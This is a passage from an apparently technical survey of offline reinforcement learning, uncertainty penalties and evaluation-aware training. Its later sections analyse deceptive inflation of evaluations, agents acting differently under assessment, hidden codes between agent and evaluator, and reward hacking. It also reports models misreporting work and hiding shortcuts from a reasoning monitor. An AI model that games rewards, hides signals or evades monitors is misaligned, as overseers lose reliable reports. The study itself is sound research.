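A model can generalise only so far. Yu and colleagues also had the four-legged robot run at wider angles. At 45 degrees, it scored 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best logged episode. At 60 degrees, it scored 841, about the same as the average logged episode, and at 90 degrees it scored −503. The penalty was in place throughout, so it doesn't ensure that a policy will succeed far from the data.

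### Training the model together with the policy

In the methods above, the developer trains the model first and then fits the policy to it. Chow, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, trained both with a single objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, did so too, with the reward

r̃ = (1 − γ)·log r + log[p(s′|s,a)/q(s′|s,a)] + a constant

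Here p is the real probability of the next situation s′ and q is the model's. The middle term is negative when the model generates an event that is less likely in reality than in the model. Nobody knows p, so the method estimates this term with a classifier trained to tell real events from simulated ones. If the classifier is perfect and all rewards are positive, the expected discounted sum of r̃ in the model is at most the logarithm of the policy's expected return in the real environment. Changing either the model or the policy to increase this sum therefore raises a lower bound on performance.

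One of their experiments shows how a crude model narrows behaviour. They put an agent in a grid with obstacles and made the model give the same predictions for every square in a three-by-three block, so it couldn't represent individual obstacles. Without the correction term, the agent tried to go through a wall. With the term, it reached its goal by keeping away from the obstacles, but it also avoided safe squares. A more detailed model would have made many of these detours unnecessary.

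Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the term from the policy's reward in more complex tasks where their agents could collect new data, because it made performance worse. They explain that the term does the opposite of an exploration bonus, keeping the agent away from places where new data would improve the model.

Joint training can also make the model less accurate. Under this objective, the ideal model produces high-return episodes more often than they occur in reality. In a pushing task, the simulated puck drifted towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. An auditor who ran the policy in this model and added up the ordinary rewards would tend to overestimate the policy's return, and would also need the correction term.

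### What the agent stops doing

Ni and colleagues illustrate the downside of caution with an agent that chooses between two actions 100 times. In the logs, one action succeeds half of the time and the other never appears. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always takes the logged action, however good the other one is. Their unpenalised agent tries the unlogged action and then keeps whichever seems better.

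An adaptive agent might try the unlogged action ten times and then always make the right choice. If the unlogged action succeeds 90% of the time, this agent averages 90 successes, compared with 50 for the cautious agent. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the adaptive agent averages 46. Adapting therefore gains 40 successes in the first case and loses 4 in the second, but it makes the agent much harder to evaluate. From the logs, a developer can tell that the cautious agent's value is 50, but only that the adaptive agent's is somewhere between 45 and 100. A developer who insisted on an accurate estimate would have to remove the agent's ability to adapt.

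The same thing could happen if conditions changed after deployment. If the logged action's success rate fell to 20%, the cautious agent would keep choosing it, and an estimate from the old logs would still be 50. The evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. When Ni and colleagues removed their agent's memory, its score in the mazes fell from 43.2 to 1.3, but its scores for walking and running changed by less than five points. These benchmarks keep the environment fixed, so they don't test how well a penalised agent copes with change.

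Some of the loss comes from learning only from logs. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the penalised policy of Yu and colleagues scored 13,485, compared with 15,986 for the best logged episode and 25,716 for an agent that could experiment. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a loss if the best policy takes actions missing from the logs. Better logs can greatly improve results. Kidambi and colleagues' four-legged robot scored 3,663 when it learned from logs of a partly trained policy, but 1,001 when it learned from logs of random behaviour.

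A penalty can also reduce variety without any immediate loss. Suppose a delivery agent could take five equally fast routes, but most of its logs cover one of them. The penalty favours that route, so the agent's new logs cover only that one, and the uncertainty about the others never falls. The loss comes if that route closes and the agent has to choose among alternatives on which it has little data.

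### Groups with few records

Because caution depends on the amount of data, it can affect groups of people differently. In the earlier example of a service, action A succeeds in 50% of cases and action B in 60%, but B makes up only 10% of the logs. Say these rates hold for two groups, one with 10,000 records and the other with 100, and the developer trains a policy for each group by maximising its value minus two standard errors. The larger group always gets B, for a value of 0.60, while the smaller group gets B only 13% of the time, for a value of about 0.51.

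The smaller group therefore has about nine more failures per 100 people, although B works equally well for both groups. If the groups' shares of users match their shares of the records, the extra failures lower the overall success rate by less than 0.001, so a developer who checks only the overall rate won't notice. The smaller group would need about 2,500 records before the rule always gave it B. If records kept arriving in the same proportions, the larger group would have 250,000 by then.

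Combining the records would solve the problem here, because both groups would always get B. But if B succeeded in only 40% of the smaller group's cases, combining the records would reduce that group's value to 0.40, while the overall value would still be about 0.598. Removing the penalty is also risky. The smaller group would average 0.56, but only because the rarely logged action happens to be better.

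Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, found that ordinary training on logs can widen gaps between groups. They studied the timing of messages that remind patients to collect prescriptions. Women already collected theirs more often than men, and a policy trained to increase the overall rate widened the difference. They propose a method that limits the gap during training. But they didn't test uncertainty penalties or compare groups with many and few records, so their results don't show whether caution makes such gaps worse. Limiting the gap also requires estimating how well the policy performs for each group, and that estimate would be unreliable for a group with 100 records.

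### Making the surroundings more predictable

An agent can also become easier to predict by changing its environment. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents with the reward log p(s), where p is a probability distribution fitted to the situations the agent has met so far in the episode, so more familiar situations earn a higher reward. An agent could get a high reward by doing nothing in a quiet environment, but it has to act where disturbances are constant. Their illustration is a robot that builds a shelter. Building it involves some unfamiliar experiences at first, but the shelter then protects the robot from changing weather.

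The agents received no reward for the tasks themselves, but they learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, dodge fireballs in the video game *Doom* and keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. So avoiding unusual situations can produce active and useful behaviour.

Minimizing surprise is more troubling when the surprise comes from people. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the idea to energy pricing, and equates reducing the agent's surprise with reducing day-to-day changes in people's energy use. Stable use may suit the electricity grid, but a household might have good reasons to change its habits.

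A similar incentive could arise in recommender systems. Suppose the training objective penalises the squared difference between the predicted click probability and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for no click). If a user clicks on half of the recommendations, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 0.25. If the user clicks on 90% or 10% of them, the error is 0.09. The penalty therefore favours making users' behaviour more one-sided, even if the system already predicts each user's click rate exactly. A penalty on disagreement among models wouldn't have this effect once data were plentiful, because the models would all predict 50% for the user who clicks half the time.

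Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained for long-term results have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Their argument is about reward, but a penalty on prediction error could strengthen this incentive if users who are easy to satisfy are also easy to predict. Carroll and colleagues propose using past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change preferences. Developers could then train it to stay within "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without it.

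A recommender's predictions could also improve because its audience changes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. It also warns that removing an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent incidental changes. Preventing every change would be undesirable anyway, since people sometimes change their minds because of good arguments.

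Users may be able to resist persuasion by recommender systems. In the mathematical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), people who deliberately ignore some recommendations can do so if they follow certain strategies. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this work to social networks. Neither paper measures how often real users resist in this way.

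Accurate predictions of behaviour may be a poor measure of how well a recommender serves people. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that people's behaviour often doesn't match what they want on reflection. Someone might watch a video only because it is eye-catching, and then get more videos like it. An accurate estimate of that person's future clicks might not show whether the recommendations are good.

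### When narrow behaviour is desirable

When an unfamiliar action might kill someone, a developer may reasonably prefer a familiar action with a lower predicted return. Futoma and colleagues banned rare treatments in their intensive-care study partly for this reason.

Experiments with simulated robots give this view some support. When Berseth and colleagues added their reward for familiar situations to an ordinary reward for walking, a humanoid learned faster and fell less often. Kidambi and colleagues found that without safeguards, performance improved at first but then quickly deteriorated on three of the four robots, while with their HALT state it improved almost steadily.

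Caution also tends to work better when the logs cover a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues' unpenalised method was among the best on 10 of 18 datasets with low-quality behaviour or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with better behaviour and narrow coverage. They suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

But uncertainty is only a rough guide to danger. For a walking robot, falling is both unusual and harmful, so avoiding the unusual prevents harm. In a hospital, the uncertainty penalty would be small for a harmful treatment that doctors use often and large for a harmless new one. If developers know which outcomes are harmful, they should penalise them directly and use the uncertainty penalty for dangers they can't specify.

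The penalty also applies only during training. An accident or a change in the environment can still put the deployed agent in an unfamiliar situation, where Yu and colleagues warn that it might behave unpredictably. HALT exists only in the simulation, so a developer who wants the real agent to stop in unfamiliar situations has to build that in separately.

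## Training the agent and its evaluator together

Most of the methods described so far use accurate estimates as a means to a higher return, but Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum treat accuracy as a goal in its own right. Their method, *evaluation-aware reinforcement learning*, may give up some return to make the agent easier to evaluate. It trains a neural network to evaluate the agent while the agent learns its task.

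### What the penalty can cost

The method looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − β · E(π)

J(π) is the expected return, averaged over starting situations, and E(π) is the average squared estimation error, which they use to define evaluability. The developer chooses β, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the evaluator is fixed, so the rule for calculating an estimate doesn't change during training. Then raising β can never increase the return of the best policy, and it can never increase the error either. To prove this, let π₁ be the best policy for β₁ and π₂ the best policy for a larger β₂, with returns J₁ and J₂ and errors E₁ and E₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own β:

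J₁ − β₁E₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁E₂

J₂ − β₂E₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂E₁

Adding these gives (β₂ − β₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so E₂ ≤ E₁. The top line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so J₂ ≤ J₁.

The bottom inequality also limits how much return is lost, because it rearranges to J₁ − J₂ ≤ β₂(E₁ − E₂). With β₁ = 0, the lost return is at most β₂ times the reduction in squared error. If estimates for the best unpenalised policy are typically off by 10, their squared error is 100, and a β of 0.01 can reduce return by at most 1 unit.

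All this assumes that training finds the best policy for each β, which rarely happens with neural networks. Deshmukh and colleagues checked the result in small random environments with five situations and two actions. Over 1,000 trials for each β, neither the average return nor the average error rose as β increased.

An example shows how training can reduce the agent's return. The mathematical analysis uses an evaluator that is given a policy's value in a few assessment situations and estimates its value elsewhere as a weighted average of these. Suppose the assessment values are 40 and 60, and the evaluator weights them equally for a new situation, so it predicts 50. The agent could earn anything up to 90 there. If it earns v, the objective is v − β(v − 50)², which is highest at v = 50 + 1/(2β). With β = 0.05 this is 60, so the agent would earn 30 less than it could. With β = 0.01 it is 100,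 which is above the maximum, so the agent would earn the full 90.

This evaluator makes no error when every situation has the same value, because the average of equal numbers is that number. The paper's appendix simplifies the problem by allowing any set of values, including values that no policy could achieve. It then derives an upper limit on the return and a proof that several different sets of values can be optimal. Both results are wrong, because in the simplified problem every situation can have the same value, however large, with zero error. The return therefore has no upper limit, and no set of values is optimal. The trade-off theorem doesn't rely on this simplification, so it still holds.

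### Short runs instead of old logs

The penalty needs a new estimate every time training changes the policy. Fitted Q-evaluation would have to learn a new value function after each update. Importance sampling requires no fitting, but its weights become extreme in long episodes. Deshmukh and colleagues wanted a method that needed little computation at each update, so they didn't use the standard estimators in training. Instead, they run the policy briefly in an *assessment environment*, a cheap or safe setting, and train an evaluator to use the results to predict the policy's value in deployment.

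The policy must be able to act in both environments, so every action in the assessment must also exist in deployment, and both environments must use the same kinds of measurements to describe situations. In most of the experiments, the two environments also had the same dynamics and rewards.

In the assessment for three simple video games, the agent played 10 steps from each of five starting positions. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one position tests whether the chicken moves forward while the road is briefly clear. In one *Space Invaders* position, a fireball is heading straight for the agent. For simulated robots, the agent acted for 25 steps from each of five positions. The team took the positions from runs of a conventionally trained agent, so that they would be positions an agent could plausibly reach.

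The estimate requires new runs of the target policy, so the method isn't off-policy evaluation in the strict sense. Training requires much longer runs in the deployment environment, because the evaluator has to learn what returns the policy gets there. The game-playing agents took 10 million steps. This is possible for a developer with a good simulator but not for a hospital that has only old records. The developer could also measure the finished policy's value by running it many times in the simulator, which is how the team obtained the true values for its tests.

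Earlier work had shown that a policy's behaviour in a few situations can reveal a lot about its value. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict a policy's return from its choices in a small set of artificial situations. Training adjusted both the situations and how the network scored the choices. On a pole-balancing task, they trained the network only on random policies that scored at most 30 out of 100. They then repeatedly adjusted other policies to raise the predicted return, and these policies reached nearly the best possible score.

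In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) trained an evaluator of this kind alongside the policy. They found that knowing how to act in three of the learned situations was enough to reproduce near-optimal swimming, and five were enough for near-optimal hopping.

Both teams used the evaluator to increase the return, so training favoured policies with high predictions. Harb and colleagues warn that this can lead to policies unlike those the evaluator learned from, and suggest checking occasionally that real performance is still improving. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid rewarding inflated predictions by penalising a prediction that is 10 too high as much as one that is 10 too low. But training can reduce this error by changing either the prediction or the agent's real performance.

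### How one round of training works

The evaluator is a small transformer, a type of neural network that relates the items in a list to one another. Its list has eleven items: the five starting positions, the five total rewards that the agent earned from them, and the situation whose value it has to predict. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in both environments and store the results, discarding the oldest.
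2. Adjust the evaluator to reduce the squared gap between its predictions and the stored deployment returns.
3. Adjust the policy to increase its return minus β times the squared gap, using the updated evaluator.

Training starts with a warm-up period, in which the policy learns only from the return while the store fills. Without this warm-up, the penalty would pull the policy towards the arbitrary predictions of an untrained network.

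The evaluator learns from a small store of deployment data. In the games, each round produces 6,400 steps and the store holds 32,000, so it covers about the five latest versions of the policy. For the robots, each round produces 20,480 steps and the store holds 102,400, which also covers about five versions. Harb and colleagues, by contrast, used 2,000 different policies with 500 runs each for a swimming task. Five versions of one policy are much easier to collect, but they provide little evidence about how value varies among policies that behave very differently.

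Changing the policy affects its assessment returns as well as its deployment return, and step 3 takes both effects into account. Write V for the policy's value in some situation, V̂ for the prediction, and A₁ to A₅ for the assessment returns. The policy's parameters then move in the direction

∇V − 2β · (V − V̂) · (∇V − ∇V̂), where ∇V̂ = Σ (∂V̂/∂Aᵢ) · ∇Aᵢ

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that increases a quantity fastest. In the earlier example, V was 90, V̂ was 50 and β was 0.05, so 2β(V − V̂) is 4 and the expression is −3∇V + 4∇V̂. Training therefore lowers the agent's real performance and changes its behaviour in the assessment so that the prediction rises. It stops lowering performance once the gap between V and V̂ has shrunk to 1/(2β), which is 10.

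If the numbers were reversed, with a value of 50 and a prediction of 90, the expression would be 5∇V − 4∇V̂. Training would improve real performance and lower the prediction, possibly by making the agent do worse in the assessment. Deshmukh and colleagues see this as an incentive for the agent to behave in the assessment in ways that are informative about its value, though the same incentive might also reward a hidden signal.

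### The penalty also rewards steady returns

As mentioned earlier, the penalty also favours steady returns, because training uses the return G of a single run in place of the true value V. To see why, expand the squared gap for a given starting situation:

(G − V̂)² = (G − V)² + 2(G − V)(V − V̂) + (V − V̂)²

The average of G is V. The deployment run is also independent of the assessment runs that determine V̂, so the middle term averages zero. That leaves

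average of (G − V̂)² = Var(G) + average of (V − V̂)²

where Var(G) is the variance of returns from that starting situation. Training therefore maximises the expected return, minus β times the estimation error, minus β times the average variance of the return.

The variance term is similar to the penalty that Panda and colleagues use to get consistent results in manufacturing, but it includes only differences between episodes with the same start, while theirs includes all differences between episodes. If patients who arrive mildly ill always score 80 and those who arrive severely ill always score 20, the term is zero.

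Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always earns 50 and a risky one that earns 0 or 110 with equal probability, and the evaluator already predicts the average return of each exactly. The risky action earns 55 on average, with a variance of 3,025. With β = 0.01, it scores 55 − 30.25 = 24.75, so the agent learns to choose the safe action. This loses 5 units of average return without making the evaluator's estimates any more accurate.

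A larger β could even make the estimate worse. With sampled returns, the trade-off theorem applies to the sum of the squared error and the variance of the returns, so the squared error can rise if the variance falls by more. Suppose two policies have the same expected return. The estimate for the first is off by 1 and its returns have a variance of 100, so its penalty is 1² + 100 = 101. The estimate for the second is off by 5 but its returns never vary, so its penalty is 5² + 0 = 25. The second policy scores better in training, although it is harder to evaluate by the paper's definition.

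Penalising variance may not reduce average return much. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) reports average returns comparable to those of its baselines with much less variance, and Panda and colleagues reduced the variance of returns by up to 83% in their test environments. An agent loses little return if a steady way of doing the task works about as well as a volatile one. But the penalty can make training less reliable. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compared nine ways of penalising the spread of returns and found that those based on variance led to unstable policy updates.

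The term may also discourage the agent from choosing randomly, since random choices can make its returns vary. The agent could then become easier to evaluate with its own evaluator but harder to evaluate by importance sampling, which usually works better for randomised policies.

A developer could remove the variance term by running the policy twice from each starting situation. If the two returns are G and G′, the product (G − V̂)(G′ − V̂) averages exactly (V − V̂)², because the chance deviations in the two runs are independent. Islam and colleagues explain that the gradient of a variance penalty also requires independent runs, which makes the penalty hard to use with a fixed set of logs. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) points out that this requirement isn't an obstacle when the agent can be run repeatedly, as it could be in the simulators Deshmukh and colleagues used for training.

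The drawback is that the product is noisy. For the risky action above, it is 3,025 half the time and −3,025 the other half. Its average is correctly zero, but the sample average over 100 pairs of runs would still typically be off by about 300.

The right β depends on the units of reward. *An Alternative to Variance* notes that multiplying rewards by c multiplies the expected return by c but the variance by c². The squared error also grows by a factor of c². A developer who switches from counting dollars to counting cents therefore has to divide β by 100 to get the same policy. So the β of 0.01 or 0.1 in the video games isn't comparable with the 0.0005 for the robots.

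### What the experiments found

To test the trade-off, Deshmukh and colleagues trained an evaluator on all the policies that appeared during an ordinary training run of 10 million steps, froze it, and then used it to train new agents from scratch with different values of β. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. In all three games (*Asterix*, *Freeway* and *Space Invaders*), a higher β reduced both the error and the return. When the evaluator kept learning alongside the agent, returns stayed close to those of ordinary training and the error generally remained low.

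Faccio and colleagues used an evaluator to improve image classifiers. They trained the evaluator only on classifiers with at most 12% accuracy, froze it, and used it to produce a classifier with about 65% accuracy. When the evaluator kept learning from new classifiers and tested them on 50 images, accuracy reached 87%. A frozen evaluator can help produce policies much better than those it learned from, but an evaluator does better if it keeps learning from the policies that training produces.

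Deshmukh and colleagues compared the co-learned evaluator with four standard methods: fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling with whole-episode weights, per-decision importance sampling and a doubly robust estimate. All of them evaluated the same penalised policies and had the same deployment episodes from training. The co-learned evaluator had the lowest average absolute error in all three games, whether β was 0.01 or 0.1.

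Only the co-learned evaluator used the assessment runs, which were too short for the importance-sampling methods and didn't discount later rewards. These runs added 50 steps to each round's 6,400, or about 0.8%, so the evaluator's better results didn't come from having much more data. Unlike the standard methods, which were built for policies in general, it had learned throughout training to interpret this agent's assessments.

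Another comparison paired agents trained in the ordinary way, using the advantage actor-critic algorithm, with standard evaluation methods, and penalised agents with their own evaluators. In the games, penalised agents with a β of 0.01 achieved returns nearly as high as those of ordinary agents, and their evaluators had lower error than any of the four standard methods.

The table shows results for three simulated robots: a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a four-legged walker (Ant). The first four columns of numbers give the average absolute error, and the last gives the penalised agent's return divided by the ordinary agent's. All figures are averages over 20 seeds, with standard errors, and β was 0.0005. The comparison omits whole-episode importance sampling because its variance was too high over 1,000 steps.

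| Task | Fitted Q-evaluation | Per-decision importance sampling | Doubly robust | Co-learned evaluator | Relative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 29.19 ± 4.76 | 5.28 ± 0.66 | 7.29 ± 1.94 | 4.18 ± 0.49 | 1.052 ± 0.005 |
| Reacher | 62.22 ± 3.49 | 37.33 ± 8.12 | 35.30 ± 2.87 | 13.90 ± 0.26 | 1.000 ± 0.001 |
| Ant | 46.58 ± 5.94 | 28.38 ± 5.48 | 15.80 ± 5.74 | 16.47 ± 6.61 | 0.999 ± 0.004 |

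The advantage is clear only on Reacher, where the co-learned evaluator's error was less than half that of the best standard method. On HalfCheetah, it beat per-decision importance sampling by 1.1, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the two figures. On Ant, the doubly robust estimate did slightly better, but by far less than the standard errors.

The penalty caused almost no loss of return on any of these tasks, and on HalfCheetah the penalised agent did about 5% better. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the best possible policies and a fixed evaluator. In practice, training usually doesn't reach the best policy, and a penalty can sometimes help it get closer.

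The penalty may also have done little harm to performance because it hardly affected the robots' behaviour. With β at 0.0005, a gap of 16 between value and prediction makes the incentive to increase the return 1.6% stronger or weaker (2 × 0.0005 × 16). Individual returns may have differed from the prediction by much more than 16, but to that extent the penalty was rewarding steadier returns. So the greater accuracy could come mostly from a better evaluator, with the agent itself no easier to evaluate than before. Comparing whole procedures can't show whether it does, because the policy and the evaluator both change. The natural test is to train an evaluator in the same way alongside an agent with β set to zero, and see how much less accurate it is.

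### Does co-learning remove the trade-off?

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from using a fixed evaluator and isn't inherent to their approach. This is partly right. The proof above still works if we replace each policy with a pair of a policy and an evaluator, so if training finds the best pair, a larger β still can't increase the return. But joint training does change how much return can be lost, which is now at most β times the lowest error that any available evaluator could achieve for the best unpenalised policy.

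In the example where the agent could earn 90 and the fixed evaluator predicted 50, an evaluator trained with the agent might learn to predict 90. The error would then be zero, and the agent would lose no reward. But if five short runs don't show whether an agent has the skill that earns 90, the evaluator may be unable to tell good policies from bad ones, and the penalty can still reduce performance.

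Co-learning also can't stop the variance term from penalizing actions whose outcomes are random. No evaluator can predict a coin toss, so the risky action in the earlier example would still score 24.75, against 50 for the safe one. An agent trained this way might refuse worthwhile gambles even when the evaluator's estimates of their expected value are exact.

The other drawback is dependence on one evaluator. The training makes the agent's value easy for a particular network to predict from the results of a particular assessment, and other methods may not benefit. In a separate navigation experiment, where the assessment and deployment environments had different dynamics, standard estimators were about as inaccurate for the penalised policy as for an ordinary one.

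Using the same evaluator for training and testing can be badly misleading. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) notes that methods which maximise a learned critic's score get the highest scores from that critic "by construction", so it compares methods using a scorer that was not used in training. Co-learning is less circular, because the evaluator has to match real returns, and Deshmukh and colleagues measured its errors against many real runs. But once the agent is in use, there may be no real runs to check against. If conditions change so that a situation once worth 90 is now worth 40, but the assessment stays the same, the evaluator will receive the same inputs and still predict 90.

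A developer could train a second evaluator that never influences the policy. If its error were much larger than the first evaluator's, the policy would probably have adapted to the first. The second evaluator should also use different starting positions, because two evaluators that rely on the same five tests are likely to miss the same things.

Better assessments might reduce the dependence. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the starting positions by a rule of thumb and the evaluator receives only the total reward from each short run. They suggest giving the evaluator the full record of what the agent did. Poorly chosen starting positions can also hide differences between agents. If one *Freeway* agent waits for gaps in the traffic and another always moves forward, both will move forward from a position where the road is clear and earn the same reward. Unless another starting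 position includes traffic, the evaluator has to predict the same value for both. If it was trained alongside the careful agent, its prediction may be accurate for that agent and far too high for the reckless one.

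## Whether the pressure rewards deceptive behaviour

An agent trained alongside its evaluator can lower its penalty by changing how it acts during the assessment, so this training might teach it to mislead the people or programs that evaluate it.

*Deception* here means conduct that makes an evaluator believe something false about deployment. If the evaluator is a program, its output counts as its belief. The definition doesn't require intent, because a false report misleads its reader with or without it, and intent is hard to establish even when a model writes out its reasoning. *why do models task game*, a study of language models that misreport their own work, found that their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." The study couldn't determine how much of the misreporting was intended to deceive and how much came from a habit that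 happens to produce false reports.

### Why overstating performance doesn't pay

The main argument that evaluability training doesn't reward deception is that it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Suppose an agent earns 70 in deployment. Estimates of 95 and 45 both have a squared error of 625, so with a penalty weight of β = 0.01, each lowers the agent's objective by 6.25. An estimate of 70 carries no penalty. The agent also gains nothing from a high estimate, because the rest of the objective is its real return.

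The incentives are very different if a developer trains the agent to maximise the estimate itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a case where people rate an agent's work but see only part of what it does. The average rating equals the true return, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. An agent can therefore improve its ratings by increasing the overestimates, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. It can also reduce the underestimates at the expense of real performance, for example by spending time making good work visible, which the paper calls *overjustification*. The paper proves that if the top-rated policy has a higher average rating than the truly best policy but a lower true return, it must do at least one of these things more than the best policy does.

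Suppose policy X earns 90 and its estimate is 80, while policy Y earns 70 and its estimate is 95. Training on the estimate selects Y. Evaluability training gives X a score of 90 − 100β and Y a score of 70 − 625β, so X scores higher for any β ≥ 0.

The penalty discourages misleading behaviour but doesn't rule it out. With β = 0.01, a gap of 30 between value and estimate incurs a penalty of 9, so training would still favour the behaviour that caused the gap if that behaviour brought in 10 more reward. With the β of 0.0005 that Deshmukh and colleagues used for simulated robots, the penalty for the same gap would be only 0.45.

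A developer who trains several agents and deploys the one with the highest estimate is also likely to overestimate its performance, for the same reason as in the earlier search for the best-looking policy. Choosing this way favours agents with overestimated performance, even though no single agent's training rewards an overestimate.

### Situations that training never covers

The penalty can only correct errors in situations that come up during training. Deshmukh and colleagues trained their video-game agents for 10 million steps, or about 50,000 episodes of 200 steps. A situation that arises in one episode in a million would have about a 5% chance of appearing in that training. If it never appears, the estimate for it can be wrong by any amount without affecting the penalty.

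A larger gap can arise between training and real use. The "deployment" returns in these experiments came from simulators, so an agent could have no measured error there and still do much worse with real customers. An agent that can tell the simulator from the real world could do this consistently without being penalised.

But the objective doesn't reward behaving worse in real use either, because an agent that did equally well with real customers would get the same score in training. Evaluability training also does nothing to prevent this behaviour if it comes from some other part of training. The more likely harm is false reassurance, since people may take a small error in the simulator as evidence that the estimate will be accurate elsewhere.

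### Private codes between agent and evaluator

Joint training could also make the evaluator's estimate accurate while the agent's behaviour in the assessment misleads anyone else who watches. Suppose the assessment is a short game in which the agent collects coins. One version of the agent earns 70 in deployment and collects three coins in the assessment, while another earns 30 and collects seven. The evaluator can learn that fewer coins mean a better agent and predict both values exactly, but a person watching would rank them in the wrong order.

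Training could reinforce such a pattern once it had appeared by chance. When the estimate is too low, the penalty shifts the agent's assessment behaviour towards whatever the evaluator currently associates with higher value. If the evaluator has come to associate high value with few coins, the agent learns to collect fewer. Missing those coins doesn't directly lower the agent's return, which counts only deployment rewards.

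A well-known example of two networks developing a code comes from image translation. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a pair of networks trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps and the other turned maps back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructions that matched the original photographs. These goals conflict because real maps leave out details needed to reconstruct the photograph, such as the colour of a roof.

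The networks met both goals by hiding the missing details in the map. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the second network reproduced the dots almost perfectly. Increasing the map's contrast revealed faint variations in areas that had looked blank. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

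Chu and colleagues found that they could get the receiving network to produce almost any photograph they chose by making invisible changes to an unrelated map. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the network was learning to respond to fainter signals. The researchers advise caution with any training objective that passes one network's output into another.

Evaluability training has this structure, but the pressure to develop a code is probably weaker. A map can hide a lot of detail, whereas the evaluator of Deshmukh and colleagues receives only five total rewards, which random events in the game also affect. The second image network had no other source for the missing details, but the evaluator could often predict well without using the assessment, because it is also given the situation whose value it must predict and learns from a few recent versions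 of the agent, which probably perform similarly.

The agents in these experiments also had little opportunity to behave differently in the assessment than in deployment. They chose actions based only on the current situation, and in most experiments the assessment had the same rules as deployment. An agent that missed coins on purpose in one position would also miss them if that position came up in deployment. It could avoid losing coins in deployment only by treating the five assessment positions differently from similar ones. An agent that has memory or reads instructions would have many more ways to tell assessment from deployment.

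One of their experiments shows how hard it can be to know what an evaluator is responding to. The agent had to cross a square with two obstacles, but it was assessed on three steps from each of four positions in an open field, where each step was twice as long. The co-learned evaluator's average error was 1.65, compared with 1.97 for the best standard method applied to the same agent. Yet the open field had no obstacles, so a person watching the assessment couldn't have seen whether the agent avoids them. The evaluator's estimates may have been based on something informative in how the agent crossed the field, or mostly on what recent versions of the agent had earned.

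A developer could distinguish these explanations by giving the evaluator another agent's assessment results. If the estimate barely changes, the evaluator is not using the assessment. If it changes a lot, the developer can check which differences caused the change. A large response to a difference that people would consider irrelevant, such as one missed coin, would suggest a code. A minor change to the assessment could also disrupt such an estimate, as compression disrupted the maps.

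Chu and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel to the map for the extra information, so that the image networks can store it there instead of hiding it. Similarly, the agent could openly report its expected return. Its assessment behaviour would then have less information to carry, although the report would still need checking against real returns.

### An accurate estimate of the wrong quantity

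Even a perfect estimate can mislead if the reward measures the wrong thing. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100 support tickets a day and gets a reward of 1 for each ticket it closes. Agent A closes all of them without doing anything, and 30 of the problems go away by themselves. Agent B works on every ticket and closes only those it solves, which is 60 on average.

Agent A has a value of 100, measured by closed tickets. An evaluator that predicts 100 has no error, and checking the prediction against a million real days would still show none. But a manager who takes the estimate to mean that customers are getting help will be badly mistaken. Comparing the estimate with the logged return can't reveal the problem, because both count closed tickets.

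The reward causes most of the problem, but the penalty can make it slightly worse because it also favours steady returns, and pretending to solve a problem is often more predictable than solving it. Agent A's return never varies. If each ticket has an independent 60% chance of being solved, agent B's return has a variance of 24, so with β = 0.1 agent B loses another 2.4 in addition to the 40 by which it already trails.

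Language models have often exploited rewards like this. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes many publicised examples since late 2024 of reasoning models exploiting how their tasks were specified, and warns that rewards open to such exploitation can reinforce bad behaviour that then spreads to other situations. A more accurate evaluator wouldn't prevent this. Asking customers whether their problems were solved would help more. If 30% were, a random sample of 400 closed tickets would estimate that share with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

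### When a penalty reached a model's written reasoning

Some of the closest evidence from language models comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

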